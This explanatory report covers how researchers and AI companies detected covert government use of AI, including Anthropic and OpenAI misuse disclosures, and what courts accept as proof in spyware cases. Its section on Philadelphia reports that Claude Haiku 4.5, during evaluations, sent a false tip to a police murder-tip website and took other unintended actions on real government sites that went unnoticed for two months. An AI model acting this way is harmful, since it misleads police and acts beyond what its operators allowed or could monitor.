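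## What outsiders and AI companies each saw of covert AI use, 2025 and 2026

Bloomberg's reporters could check Citizen Lab's map of Webloc customers because Penlink insiders spoke to them. AI companies also have an inside view of how their chatbots are used, because they can examine what customers type and what the model answers. In 2025 and 2026, both outsiders and AI companies exposed secret uses of AI by governments and their contractors.

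### PRISONBREAK from the outside

An influence operation tries to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Darren Linvill, who studies such operations at Clemson University, found 37 accounts on X that posted the same content at the same hours, and passed them to Citizen Lab. The lab extended the list to 53 and named the network PRISONBREAK. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues, 2025) describes how the accounts posed as Iranians and called for an uprising against Iran's government.

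The network's best-known post was a video of an Israeli air strike on Evin Prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025. News outlets republished it as real before BBC Persian called it fabricated.

| Tehran time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin, according to Human Rights Watch |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account mentions an explosion at the prison |
| 12:05 | Another posts the video, which seems to show the strike on the gate |
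| 12:06 | The first apparently genuine video of the damage that the lab could find appears on X |
| 12:09 | @TelAviv_Tehran, an account with an openly AI-generated presenter, posts a different AI video of the prison on fire |
| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts urging people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

To judge whether a video was made with AI, the researchers looked for mistakes that video generators make. In a clip of a queue at a cash machine, one person's body blurred and lost its shape. Another clip was a music video imitating three Iranian singers who had been imprisoned for supporting protests. Its crowd slid along as a single block, a double of one singer walked backwards, and another singer's neck tattoo appeared twice in one shot and was missing from the next. These errors are good evidence of AI because a camera does not produce them and an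 ordinary editor would have no reason to add them.

The evidence of AI use is weaker for the Evin video. Fittarelli and colleagues call it AI-generated but list no visual errors in it and give no scores from the online detection tools they used. BBC Persian called it "fabricated", which could also describe a video made without AI. The report is inconsistent about videos posted on 13 June, the first day of the war. The lab says in one place that it could not verify them and that some may have been AI-generated, but in a later caption it calls at least nine of them "likely AI-generated".

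Some of the network's fakes needed no AI. Accounts cropped other people's protest videos and claimed to have filmed them in their own neighbourhoods, and one clip combined looped footage with unlooped sound from another video. The lab did not state how confident it was overall that the network had used AI, and it did not identify a generator.

The lab had high confidence that the accounts were fake and coordinated. About half had registered with the same unusual email domain, which X partly masks. Nearly all the accounts were created in 2023, but they had published 99.5% of their posts since January 2025. (The text says all the accounts were created in 2023, but the appendix dates one to February 2025.) At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site, whereas most people use the phone app.

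Posting increased between 6:00 and 7:00 UTC and declined after 15:00. This matches office hours in UTC+3, Israel's time zone in summer, but Iran is only half an hour ahead. The hours are therefore better evidence of paid work than of the workers' location.

The lab had only medium confidence that @TelAviv_Tehran was coordinating with the network. It examined 83 accounts that had reshared one of @TelAviv_Tehran's posts. Seventy of them appeared to sell engagement, and all 70 had also shared PRISONBREAK posts. Two unrelated customers of the same seller would produce the same overlap, so the two Evin videos, four minutes apart, are better evidence of a connection.

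Citizen Lab could not attribute the operation conclusively. It checked ten pieces of evidence against three explanations and rated an Israeli agency or its contractor as highly likely, an American agency as medium-high and any other government as low. The first two explanations compete, so they cannot both be more likely than not. The labels are therefore best read as a ranking.

Some of the ten pieces of evidence also depend on others. The lab lists both "prior knowledge" of Israeli military action and posts timed to match it, but it inferred the prior knowledge from the timing. The video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and the lab concedes that a professional team could conceivably have made it without advance notice. A second, professionally edited video followed within an hour of the last strike, which makes improvisation less likely. The lab also cites the Israeli foreign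 minister's repost of the first video, but he may have been fooled, as the news outlets were.

The Israeli explanation is still the most convincing of the three. To confirm it, the lab would have needed account data that only X has. The lab sent X the list of accounts on 30 September 2025, and X had not responded when the lab published two days later.

### BlackCore and the missing AI

A year later, Citizen Lab's *BlackCore’s Influence Operations for Hire* (2026) examined an Israeli company that sells influence campaigns. The lab identified a training programme for government employees in Angola that included launching a supervised influence operation. It also studied how BlackCore builds fake profiles, amplifies content and reports results to its clients. Reuters had already reported on the company's alleged campaigns in France, which seemed to be linked to events such as the March 2026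 municipal elections.

The note's summary does not mention AI, and Citizen Lab filed the note under disinformation rather than under its separate heading for AI. Fake profiles long predate chatbots. BlackCore therefore counts as a covert influence operation, but not as a detected use of AI without further evidence.

### What Anthropic saw

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In the surveillance cases, users built monitoring systems with Claude or had it analyse the results.

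| Case | What users did with Claude | Who they were, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | Designed Lakana 360, which monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks | Probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service |
| Iran | Built tools including a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and collected users' identities | Two units tied to paramilitary and domestic security bodies (high confidence) |
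| China, local security | Produced guidance naming ten private citizens for "control", and profiled activists abroad | People linked to city police and state security |
| China, news monitoring | Turned 15 to 30 or more articles a day into briefings for officials | A contractor with government clients (medium confidence) |
| China, Uyghurs in Syria | Picked out people who might be vulnerable to recruitment, and drafted messages to them in Syrian Arabic | A contractor for state security (low confidence) |
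| Iran and the Gulf | Sorted social media users by location and politics | S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean firm, or someone acting for it |

In most of these cases, an outsider would have had almost nothing to examine. The Chinese briefings went to officials, so outsiders could not run an AI-text detector on them. In Mali, Claude helped write the software, but the finished system runs on the operator's own machines with other models. Someone who recorded its network traffic would have had no reason to suspect Anthropic's involvement.

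Reading the conversations established which model was involved and usually what it was used for, but not always who the user was, as the low and medium confidence levels show. Much of the evidence about operators came from what they told Claude. One user in China said they were an information security officer for the state, and staff of Iranian propaganda bodies repeatedly named their institutions and roles. Because users can lie, Anthropic also relied in the Iranian cases on official branding in the documents and public information about the people involved. In a separate weapons case, a user presented themselves as an American defence manufacturer, but Anthropic believed they were associated with a Chinese one.

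Anthropic also can't see what happens to text after it leaves Claude, so it searched the public internet to find out, as outside investigators do. It found a public post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output exactly, though only Anthropic can check the match.

### What OpenAI saw

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign, which the company named "Dark Clark", and an Iranian one, "Bogus Bylines".

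The Russian operators worked mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they ran a front called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. They seem to have written much of its published material themselves, so an AI-text detector would have found little on its website.

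According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which outsiders were not meant to see. Linvill told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught". The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

In one report, the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet had covered one such event. A Polish report about it then led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. The operators also claimed credit for events they had not caused, so their word alone was not enough, but these public traces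 support their account of the Peruvian events.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. An AI-text detector might have flagged some of them, but it would not have revealed that the journalists did not exist. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm but could not identify the firm.

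### Which operations outsiders already knew

| Operation | What outsiders had found | What the AI company added |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | All Eyes on Wagner, a research project, had tied the station to Russia's Wagner Group and tipped off Anthropic | How a coordinator used Claude for scripts, staff contracts and forged government documents |
| S2T's surveillance product | Forbidden Stories had described it in 2023 from a leaked brochure | A pilot system built with Claude |
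| Russian campaign in Latin America | Some of the false claims had drawn fact-checks and official denials | The link to Russia and to ChatGPT |
| Iranian journalists | The articles were public, but editors had accepted the authors as real | The link to Iran and to ChatGPT |
| Surveillance in Mali, China and Iran | No earlier detection that Anthropic mentions | The systems, their purpose and the use of Claude |

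Outsiders had typically found a vendor, a front or a false story, but not the AI behind it. The radio station may be an exception. All Eyes on Wagner presumably had some reason to alert an AI company about it, but Anthropic does not describe the tip's contents. Anthropic says it found seven of its nine influence cases through its own detection systems or investigations, one through this tip, and one through a tip from OpenAI about an operation in Kenya.

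Outsiders could have found some of the evidence in Anthropic's own cases. On 11 September 2025, a group of supposedly independent news sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic traced about 70 such sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. An outsider could have discovered the coordination from the publication times and shared hosting, but could only have guessed which model rewrote the articles.

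### The false tip in Philadelphia

The recipient of a message from an AI may not suspect that AI was involved. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a website where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

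This was a mistake by an AI company's own system, not a covert operation by a state. But the police had only the message, and a false tip looks much the same whether a prankster or a model sends it. Leftover chatbot phrases sometimes reveal that a model wrote a text, but a short message may not contain any. The case also shows that an AI company may not notice what its model does, even when the company is running the model itself.

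### Warning the targets

Because the decisive records are on the companies' servers, some researchers want the companies to do more with them. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) calls on the leading AI companies to help curb the use of American technology by governments that repress people abroad. It proposes that the companies make public disclosures, notify targets and preserve evidence, modelled on the warnings that Apple and WhatsApp send to people attacked with spyware, such as those WhatsApp sent in the Paragon case. Michaelsen also co-wrote the PRISONBREAK report.

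Anthropic and OpenAI already publish reports on covert AI use, but they choose which cases and details to disclose. For some influence operations, Anthropic published website addresses and account names that others can investigate. For the Chinese religious-affairs desk, which compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and others, the indicators it published were mostly the types of target, the report templates and the official vocabulary. Outsiders can use these to learn what to look for, but not to confirm the case.

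In its reports on surveillance cases, Anthropic describes bans, new detection systems and sharing information with partners and authorities, but does not mention warning the people under surveillance. WhatsApp could easily reach the people targeted because they were its users, but an AI company may know a target only as a name or social media handle that someone else typed into a prompt.

Some of the people in Anthropic's report would be easy to find, such as the organisers of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver whose route a Chinese security bureau wanted to know. The ten citizens another Chinese user listed for "control" would be much harder to warn safely, because the authorities might read the message. A warning would also be less useful to investigators than one about spyware. Citizen Lab could examine the phones of people WhatsApp had notified, but someone Claude had profiled from public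 posts would have no such evidence to give investigators.

**Preservation.** This makes the company's copy of the evidence more important. To reconstruct a case, an investigator would need the prompts, the answers, their times and the account records, which together would serve the same purpose as a phone backup. Goldstein and Lohn (2023), in *Finding Language Models in Influence Operations*, had already asked whether AI companies keep such logs, for how long, and whether they would share what they found. They also suggested that social media platforms send AI companies the posts from fake accounts they have removed, so that the companies can search their logs for the same text. If the company whose generator made the Evin video kept records, it could have identified the account responsible in a similar way.

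### Privacy, selection and local models

These proposals put users' privacy at risk. A company can find a secret police unit among its customers only by monitoring conversations, and the same monitoring covers journalists, lawyers and dissidents. Preserving evidence would also mean keeping sensitive data about the victims. In one of Anthropic's cases, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group analysed about 52,000 archived messages from conversations with people in Iran, using an account that impersonated a real activist. A company that kept such material for a future inquiry would have to protect it from hackers and from governments that demanded it. Sealed storage, a time limit and release only to an independent investigator would reduce the risk but not remove it.

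The companies choose which cases to report, so their findings are hard to use as statistics. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not as typical misuse, so nobody can calculate from them how common state surveillance with Claude is or which governments do it most. None of its surveillance cases concerns an American agency, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic found no such cases, considered the use permissible or left it out. The company also has an interest in appearing vigilant. It does admit embarrassing failures, including a case in which Claude complied across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. These admissions make the report more believable, but they don't replace an outside check of the logs.

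The most serious limit is that AI companies cannot observe models that other people run on their own computers. Banning the Malian consultant, for example, did not stop Lakana 360. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that other users switched to open-source models when the company's safeguards hindered them. Goldstein and Lohn had predicted this in 2023, and warned that the operations easiest to catch may not be representative.

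An operation may use commercial models from several companies, each of which would then see only its own part of the operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators.

Companies occasionally learn about locally run models by accident. Another report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes a ChatGPT user whose updates suggested that Chinese law enforcement had gone ahead with an operation against a prime minister without OpenAI's model. The updates also described a much larger effort to silence critics, which used at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run models that were apparently mostly Chinese. OpenAI learned about those models only because someone who knew of the operation also used ChatGPT.

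## What courts and reviewers accept as proof, 2019 to 2026

Citizen Lab and OpenAI can publish a finding without convincing anyone else first, but a regulator or judge must be convinced before they act on it. The evidence they need depends on the decision they are making.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a finding | No fixed legal standard, but a risk of being sued | Citizen Lab calling the Ontario police a potential customer |
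| Opening a regulator's inquiry | Usually no more than a plausible lead | The analysis of Glovo's courier app, sent to an authority that could inspect the servers |
| Civil judgment | The claim is more likely true than not | A dissident's claim for damages over Pegasus |
| Finding of contempt in an American civil case | "Clear and convincing" evidence, which makes the claim highly probable | WhatsApp's motion against NSO in 2026 |
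| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | A charge that a named official ordered an attack |

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Hacking Fact Finding Judgment* (2021) explains how the civil standard of proof applies to spyware. Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, had to prove on the balance of probabilities both that someone had hacked the phones and that her former husband was responsible. Even if she proved the hacking, he did not have to show that another state had done it. The judge found that she had proved both points.

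A claim can meet this standard at each step and still be doubtful as a whole. If an investigator is 80% sure that someone hacked a phone and, assuming that, 60% sure which government did it, the combined claim has a 48% probability (0.8 × 0.6). Courts usually consider each step separately and do not multiply the probabilities, but a report that names a government as the hacker makes the combined claim.

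### What convinced the court in WhatsApp v. NSO

In May 2019 WhatsApp discovered that attackers were installing spyware on phones by calling them through its app. It fixed the flaw, and on 29 October it sued NSO over attacks on about 1,400 devices. Citizen Lab had volunteered to identify which targets belonged to civil society. Its *NSO Group / Q Cyber Technologies* (2019) reports more than 100 cases involving human rights defenders and journalists in at least 20 countries.

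In *WhatsApp Inc. et al. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited et al* (2024), Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found NSO liable without a trial. She held that NSO had broken federal and Californian computer-misuse laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO had earlier spent more than three years arguing that American courts could not hear the case.

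| Question | What settled it |
|---|---|
| Did NSO's system send messages through WhatsApp that installed Pegasus? | NSO appeared to acknowledge it |
| Did Pegasus code pass through servers in California? | Evidence of 43 transmissions in May 2019 |
| Did NSO choose those servers on purpose? | The court assumed so, as a penalty for withholding source code |
| Did NSO act with intent? | It had redesigned Pegasus to avoid detection after WhatsApp's fix |
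| Did NSO reverse engineer WhatsApp? | NSO did not dispute that it must have done so |

None of these answers came from civil society forensics, and the order does not mention Citizen Lab. Evidence of the 43 transmissions almost certainly came from company records. NSO had made some of its source code available, but only to Israeli citizens in Israel, and Hamilton considered that access useless for a lawsuit in California.

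An earlier order explains why Citizen Lab's work mattered so little. NSO wanted a Canadian court to make the lab hand over its evidence. In *WhatsApp Inc. et al v. NSO Group Technologies Limited et al*, Hamilton (2024) refused the part of the request about whether Pegasus was on the phones, because WhatsApp was the more convenient source for that. She was also inclined to treat the victims' occupations as irrelevant to the legal claims. The case was about NSO's misuse of WhatsApp's systems, and NSO would have been equally liable even if every target had been a criminal.

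In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages against NSO. That October Judge Hamilton limited the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, which reduced the total to $4,447,190, the figure given in Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). She also permanently banned NSO from WhatsApp. NSO has appealed the liability findings, the ban and the damages, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), a page about the institute's May 2026 brief in the appeal.

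### Secret signatures in court

In June 2026 WhatsApp told the court that NSO was breaking the ban and asked it to hold NSO in contempt. Its evidence was a declaration by one Meta investigator, Andrew Blaich, who attributed 23 new WhatsApp accounts and a series of malicious links to NSO. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that Blaich said the accounts had technical and behavioural signatures Meta had previously linked to NSO's testing. These included registration patterns, device information and connections to known NSO servers. He withheld the details because WhatsApp feared they would help spyware companies evade detection.

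Hamilton denied the motion on 16 October. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting the detail in its evidence. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, stresses that Hamilton found only that WhatsApp had not proved a violation to the required standard, not that NSO had obeyed the ban.

Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that forcing platforms to reveal such methods would "lead to complete impunity for the spyware industry." The danger is real, and Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because continuing might have exposed security information. But a judge who punished a company based on signatures nobody else could examine would have no way to catch a mistake. American courts can seal evidence or restrict it to the other side's lawyers and experts, though the platform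 would still have to trust people its opponent pays.

Citizen Lab has kept its 2018 fingerprints and its Android trace, BIGPRETZEL, secret, so they would face the same objection. Readers may accept them because of the lab's record, but an opponent in court could ask to see how they work.

### A judgment that relied on Citizen Lab

Civil society forensics had much more influence in London. Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist who lives there, sued Saudi Arabia for hacking two of his iPhones in 2018. Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab gave evidence about text messages on the phones. Citizen Lab's *Saudi Arabia Ordered to Pay £3m to London Dissident Over Pegasus Spying* (2026) says that links in the messages led to KINGDOM, the operator behind the attack on Omar Abdulaziz in Quebec.

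Two judges accepted the attribution of the hacking to Saudi Arabia. In 2022, while Saudi Arabia was still contesting the case, the first found on the balance of probabilities that it had carried out the attack. Saudi Arabia appealed on state immunity but did not challenge that finding, and it later stopped taking part. In January 2026 the second judge gave judgment without a trial in *Ghanem Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (Saini, 2026) because Saudi Arabia had no real prospect of defending the claim. LBC quotes his conclusion that there was a "compelling basis" for finding that Saudi Arabia had directed or authorised the hacking.

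The court identified the operator from forensics together with evidence that NSO sold Pegasus only to state bodies, that Al-Masarir was a well-known critic of the Saudi royal family, and that a Saudi prince had telephoned him in 2017 with threats. The case was undefended, which makes it a weak test of expert evidence, so the 2022 finding is the better precedent for investigators.

Courts can also dismiss a case without considering good forensic evidence. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) covers a suit against NSO by staff of the news outlet El Faro, whom Pegasus customers had attacked at least 226 times. The plaintiffs wanted the court to make NSO name the customer responsible, but a judge in California dismissed the suit on 30 September 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. The plaintiffs' lawyers plan to appeal.

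### What NSO's own documents confirmed

WhatsApp v. NSO produced evidence that could be used to check civil society forensics, although the case did not depend on them. NSO had to disclose training material, product descriptions and testimony. In July 2026 Amnesty International compared these with what investigators had worked out from phones and servers.

| What investigators had inferred | What NSO's documents and witnesses disclosed |
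|---|---|
| Each customer has its own attack accounts and domains | A team called White Services created new ones for each customer |
| Relay servers fall into separate groups, one per operator | A 2018 product description gives each relay a single client |
| The lookups that NSO blamed for the leaked list could be part of an attack | Checking a number's network was a step in preparing an attack |
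| NSO could infect most Android phones without a click from early 2018 | NSO released an attack called "Heaven" around January 2018 |

The best evidence concerns the leaked list of 50,000 phone numbers behind the Pegasus Project, which NSO had always denied had anything to do with its technology. On 9 May 2019 an NSO sales representative sent colleagues a screenshot of a failed attempt to infect an American number. The list shows that someone selected the same number that day, in two groups that Amnesty International links to demonstration systems NSO called "Sales 3" and "Sales 6". A Peruvian number from another demonstration that month is in the same two groups, dated 7 May. It is hard to see how an unrelated list could contain NSO's own test numbers.

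Investigators can seldom check their findings against a company's own documents like this. They usually compare one inference with another, as in the 2021 peer review, where both laboratories started from the same backups. NSO wrote these documents for its own staff and customers, so it had no reason to make Amnesty's methods look good. The only similar check on spyware research is the 2015 Hacking Team leak, which confirmed the countries that Citizen Lab had named.

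Amnesty carried out the comparison itself, and outsiders cannot search the leaked list, although the court documents are public. The matches also show that some listed numbers belonged to NSO staff, so a number on the list was not always a surveillance target. The documents do not give a false positive rate for the traces on phones.

Amnesty International adds that, in hundreds of cases, it has never found evidence of two customers sharing an attack account. This is weaker support than it seems, because Amnesty uses shared accounts, among other things, to decide which attacks belong to the same customer. NSO's description of White Services is better evidence because it doesn't depend on Amnesty's grouping. Even so, a shared account shows only that two targets had the same attacker. To name the attacker, investigators need other evidence, such as the choice of targets.

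**AI detection.** Nothing comparable exists for most methods of finding hidden AI, and the exceptions confirm only single cases. Deloitte admitted in a letter that it had used AI for citations, Cursor acknowledged the model behind Composer 2, and Italian inspectors found the undisclosed rating field in Glovo's system. We can't tell from these cases how often the method that raised the suspicion is wrong. AI-text detectors can be tested on documents from before ChatGPT, which are reliably human-written, but there is no equivalent set of official documents known to be AI-written. A court could create one by compelling a ministry or its AI provider to disclose chat logs.

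### Keeping evidence that others can check

Much of the evidence for undisclosed AI use is on web pages, which their owners can change within hours, as the White House did with its report on childhood disease. In 2020, the UN Human Rights Office and the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, released the Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations, which gives guidance on preserving such evidence for courts. It covers information that any member of the public can observe, buy or request, such as a public notice, answers from a paid chatbot or a reply to a records request. It does not cover phone backups.

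The protocol divides an investigation into six stages: searching, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis. At the collection stage, an investigator saves a web page's address, source code, a full image of the page and any attached files, records who captured them and when, and calculates each file's hash. Even a tiny change to a file produces a different hash, so a matching hash months later shows that nobody has altered the copy since. It does not show that the page was truthful or that the named author wrote it, which is why verification is a separate stage.

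An investigator testing an AI system should keep the exact question, the full answer, the settings and the version of the detector or model. The Intercept lacked a full record when Gemini gave contradictory answers about the White House photograph. Courts are not bound by the protocol and may admit evidence collected in other ways. The protocol is useful mainly because it lets an opponent's expert repeat the work.

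### Expert evidence and a stalled rule

In American federal courts, Rule 702 governs expert evidence. The side that offers it must show that it is more likely than not to meet the rule's requirements. Stone, in *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI-Generated Courtroom Evidence*, lists the main ones: sufficient facts or data, reliable principles and methods, and a reliable application of those methods to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested questions for judges to ask about a method:

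- Can people test it, and have they done so?
- Have other experts reviewed it?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Are there standards for how to carry it out?
- Do specialists generally accept it?

A method does not have to meet all of these criteria, and a judge may admit evidence that does badly on one of them.

The rule is written for a witness who can answer questions. A lawyer might instead submit a detector's score with no expert to explain it. Proposed Rule 707 would hold such machine-generated evidence to the same reliability requirements as expert testimony. The proposed text, as printed by Law360, would exempt the output of "basic scientific instruments."

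The proposal has stalled. The public comment period ended in February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department believes Rule 702 already covers machine-generated evidence and that the proposal addresses a speculative future need. The American Bar Association also called the proposal redundant. In June, according to the same article, the committee that supervises the federal rules sent the proposal back for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) adds that the drafters planned a small conference for the autumn.

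For now, someone who offers a machine's output as evidence without an expert must at least meet the existing authentication rule, for example by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result.

### A flagged notice and a mislabelled model

Suppose Pangram flags a single public notice as AI-written, and someone offers the result in court. The detector has been tested, and its error rates are low. Its false positive rate on old opinion pieces was 0.1%, with an upper limit of 0.23%, and it catches about 97% of AI-written text. Pangram employees co-wrote the studies behind these figures, but a judge would probably treat that as a reason for caution rather than for excluding the result.

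How far a court could trust the flag also depends on the agency's base rate.

| Share of the agency's notices that are AI-written | Chance the flag is right, with a 0.1% false positive rate | With a 0.23% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49% | 30% |
| 1% | 91% | 81% |
| 10% | 99% | 98% |

One flag comfortably meets the civil standard of proof at an agency where one notice in a hundred is AI-written, but falls short at an agency that hardly uses chatbots.

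Applying the detector to the case is the weak point, because its error rates come mostly from newspapers and public collections of text, while a notice may consist largely of legal phrases. The investigator should first run the detector on the same agency's notices from before ChatGPT. If it flagged none of 300 old notices, its false positive rate on such notices would probably be below about 1%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 notices with none flagged. Even then, the expert could testify only that a model had probably produced or rewritten the wording, not whether an official had reviewed it.

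Model fingerprints raise other problems. In one case, an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick gave one-word answers that matched Gemma 4. Parikh's method had identified all ten models in a blind test, but this is limited evidence of accuracy, because a method that is right only 70% of the time would do that well about once in 35 attempts. The method's error rate has also not been measured for cases in which the true model is missing from the list of candidates.

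A customer suing the provider, however, would need to prove only that the model was not the one advertised, not that it was Gemma. The fingerprint is better evidence for that claim because the advertised model was among the worst matches. The provider could still argue that added instructions had changed the answers. Such instructions caused false positives in nearly every trial where Gao and colleagues' test faced them, even though its nominal false positive rate was 1%, so a "known error rate" is useful to a court only if it was measured under similar conditions.

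The match between the endpoint's token counts and Gemma's would probably be more persuasive in court, because a judge can compare the token counts on two bills without understanding the statistics. An expert would still have to explain why different models count tokens differently. As in the WhatsApp case, company records would then be the main evidence. The court could also order the provider to disclose which model it had been running.

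### What "high confidence" means

Investigators usually express their certainty in words. Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found "with high confidence" that someone had hacked Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, with Pegasus. It makes a weaker claim about Rade Bajić, a former corruption prosecutor who had received a warning from Apple. The lab considers the warning a high-confidence sign that someone targeted him with spyware of this kind, but the report does not claim that the attack succeeded or that it involved Pegasus. Its summary does not say which government attacked either man.

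This careful wording separates what happened from who did it, but it does not show how often such findings are wrong. American intelligence analysts follow a directive that gives some of their terms a numerical range. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. Under the directive, confidence is separate from likelihood and concerns the quality of the evidence, so an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads.

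Civil society reports often blur likelihood and confidence. Citizen Lab judged it "highly likely" that an Israeli agency or its contractor was behind PRISONBREAK, while Anthropic stated low, medium or high confidence when it identified users. Neither attached numbers to these terms. On the American scale, "likely" would by definition satisfy the civil standard of proof, but "high confidence" has no fixed translation.

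A laboratory could give terms like "high confidence" a meaning by publishing every finding it had labeled that way and recording which ones later evidence confirmed or contradicted. Readers could then work out a rough success rate. The Hacking Team leak allowed this once, for one list of suspected customers.

### Legal risks to investigators

A company may use the courts against investigators who accuse it. The Intercept's *They Exposed an Israeli Spyware Firm* (2024) reports that NSO tried twice to get Citizen Lab's files through the WhatsApp case, though the lab was not a party. The lab's lawyers warned that handing over the files would expose victims to further harassment, including by their own governments. Judge Hamilton called the second request "plainly overbroad" but left NSO free to try again if it had evidence that particular people the lab called civil society targets were involved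 in crime or terrorism.

NSO had by then obtained thousands of documents about the lab's investigation from WhatsApp and Meta. When investigators share evidence with a company, a court may later order the company to disclose it, even if the investigators keep their own copy encrypted.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American computer misuse law that WhatsApp used against NSO, also applies to researchers. NSO exceeded its permission because its altered version of WhatsApp extracted information about phones that an ordinary user could not get. A researcher who asks a chatbot questions gets only what any customer would, and one who examines their own phone has the owner's permission. Citizen Lab only recorded that Tangles login pages existed, and guessing a password on one would have been far riskier legally.

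In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington held that researchers who used fake profiles to test websites for discrimination would not commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by violating the sites' terms. Other countries' laws differ, so a scan or fake account that is lawful in one country may be unlawful in another.

Breaching an app's terms of service can still lead to a civil claim. Judge Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California enforced WhatsApp's ban on reverse engineering against NSO, holding that NSO must have accepted the terms because nobody could open an account without doing so. The same reasoning could apply to a researcher who opens an account to take an app apart. The judge also accepted WhatsApp's costs of investigating and repairing the breach as sufficient damage. A researcher who examines an app on their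 own phone causes far less expense than a spyware attack on 1,400 devices, but a company could try to recover what it spent responding.

**Defamation.** In England, someone sued over a defamatory statement of fact generally has to prove that the statement is substantially true or rely on another defence, such as having reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. In the United States, a public official who sues over a statement about their official conduct has to prove that it was false and that the publisher knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. Government bodies cannot sue for defamation in either country, but their officials and suppliers can. Reporting that a police force has a face-recognition module is therefore less risky than accusing a named officer of using it illegally.

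Investigators should claim only what their evidence supports. They can report that a detector flagged a notice, since others can repeat the test, but the test cannot establish that a particular official used a chatbot. Readers may still draw that conclusion, which can harm the official's reputation, so careful investigators ask the official for a response and publish the detector's known error rate.
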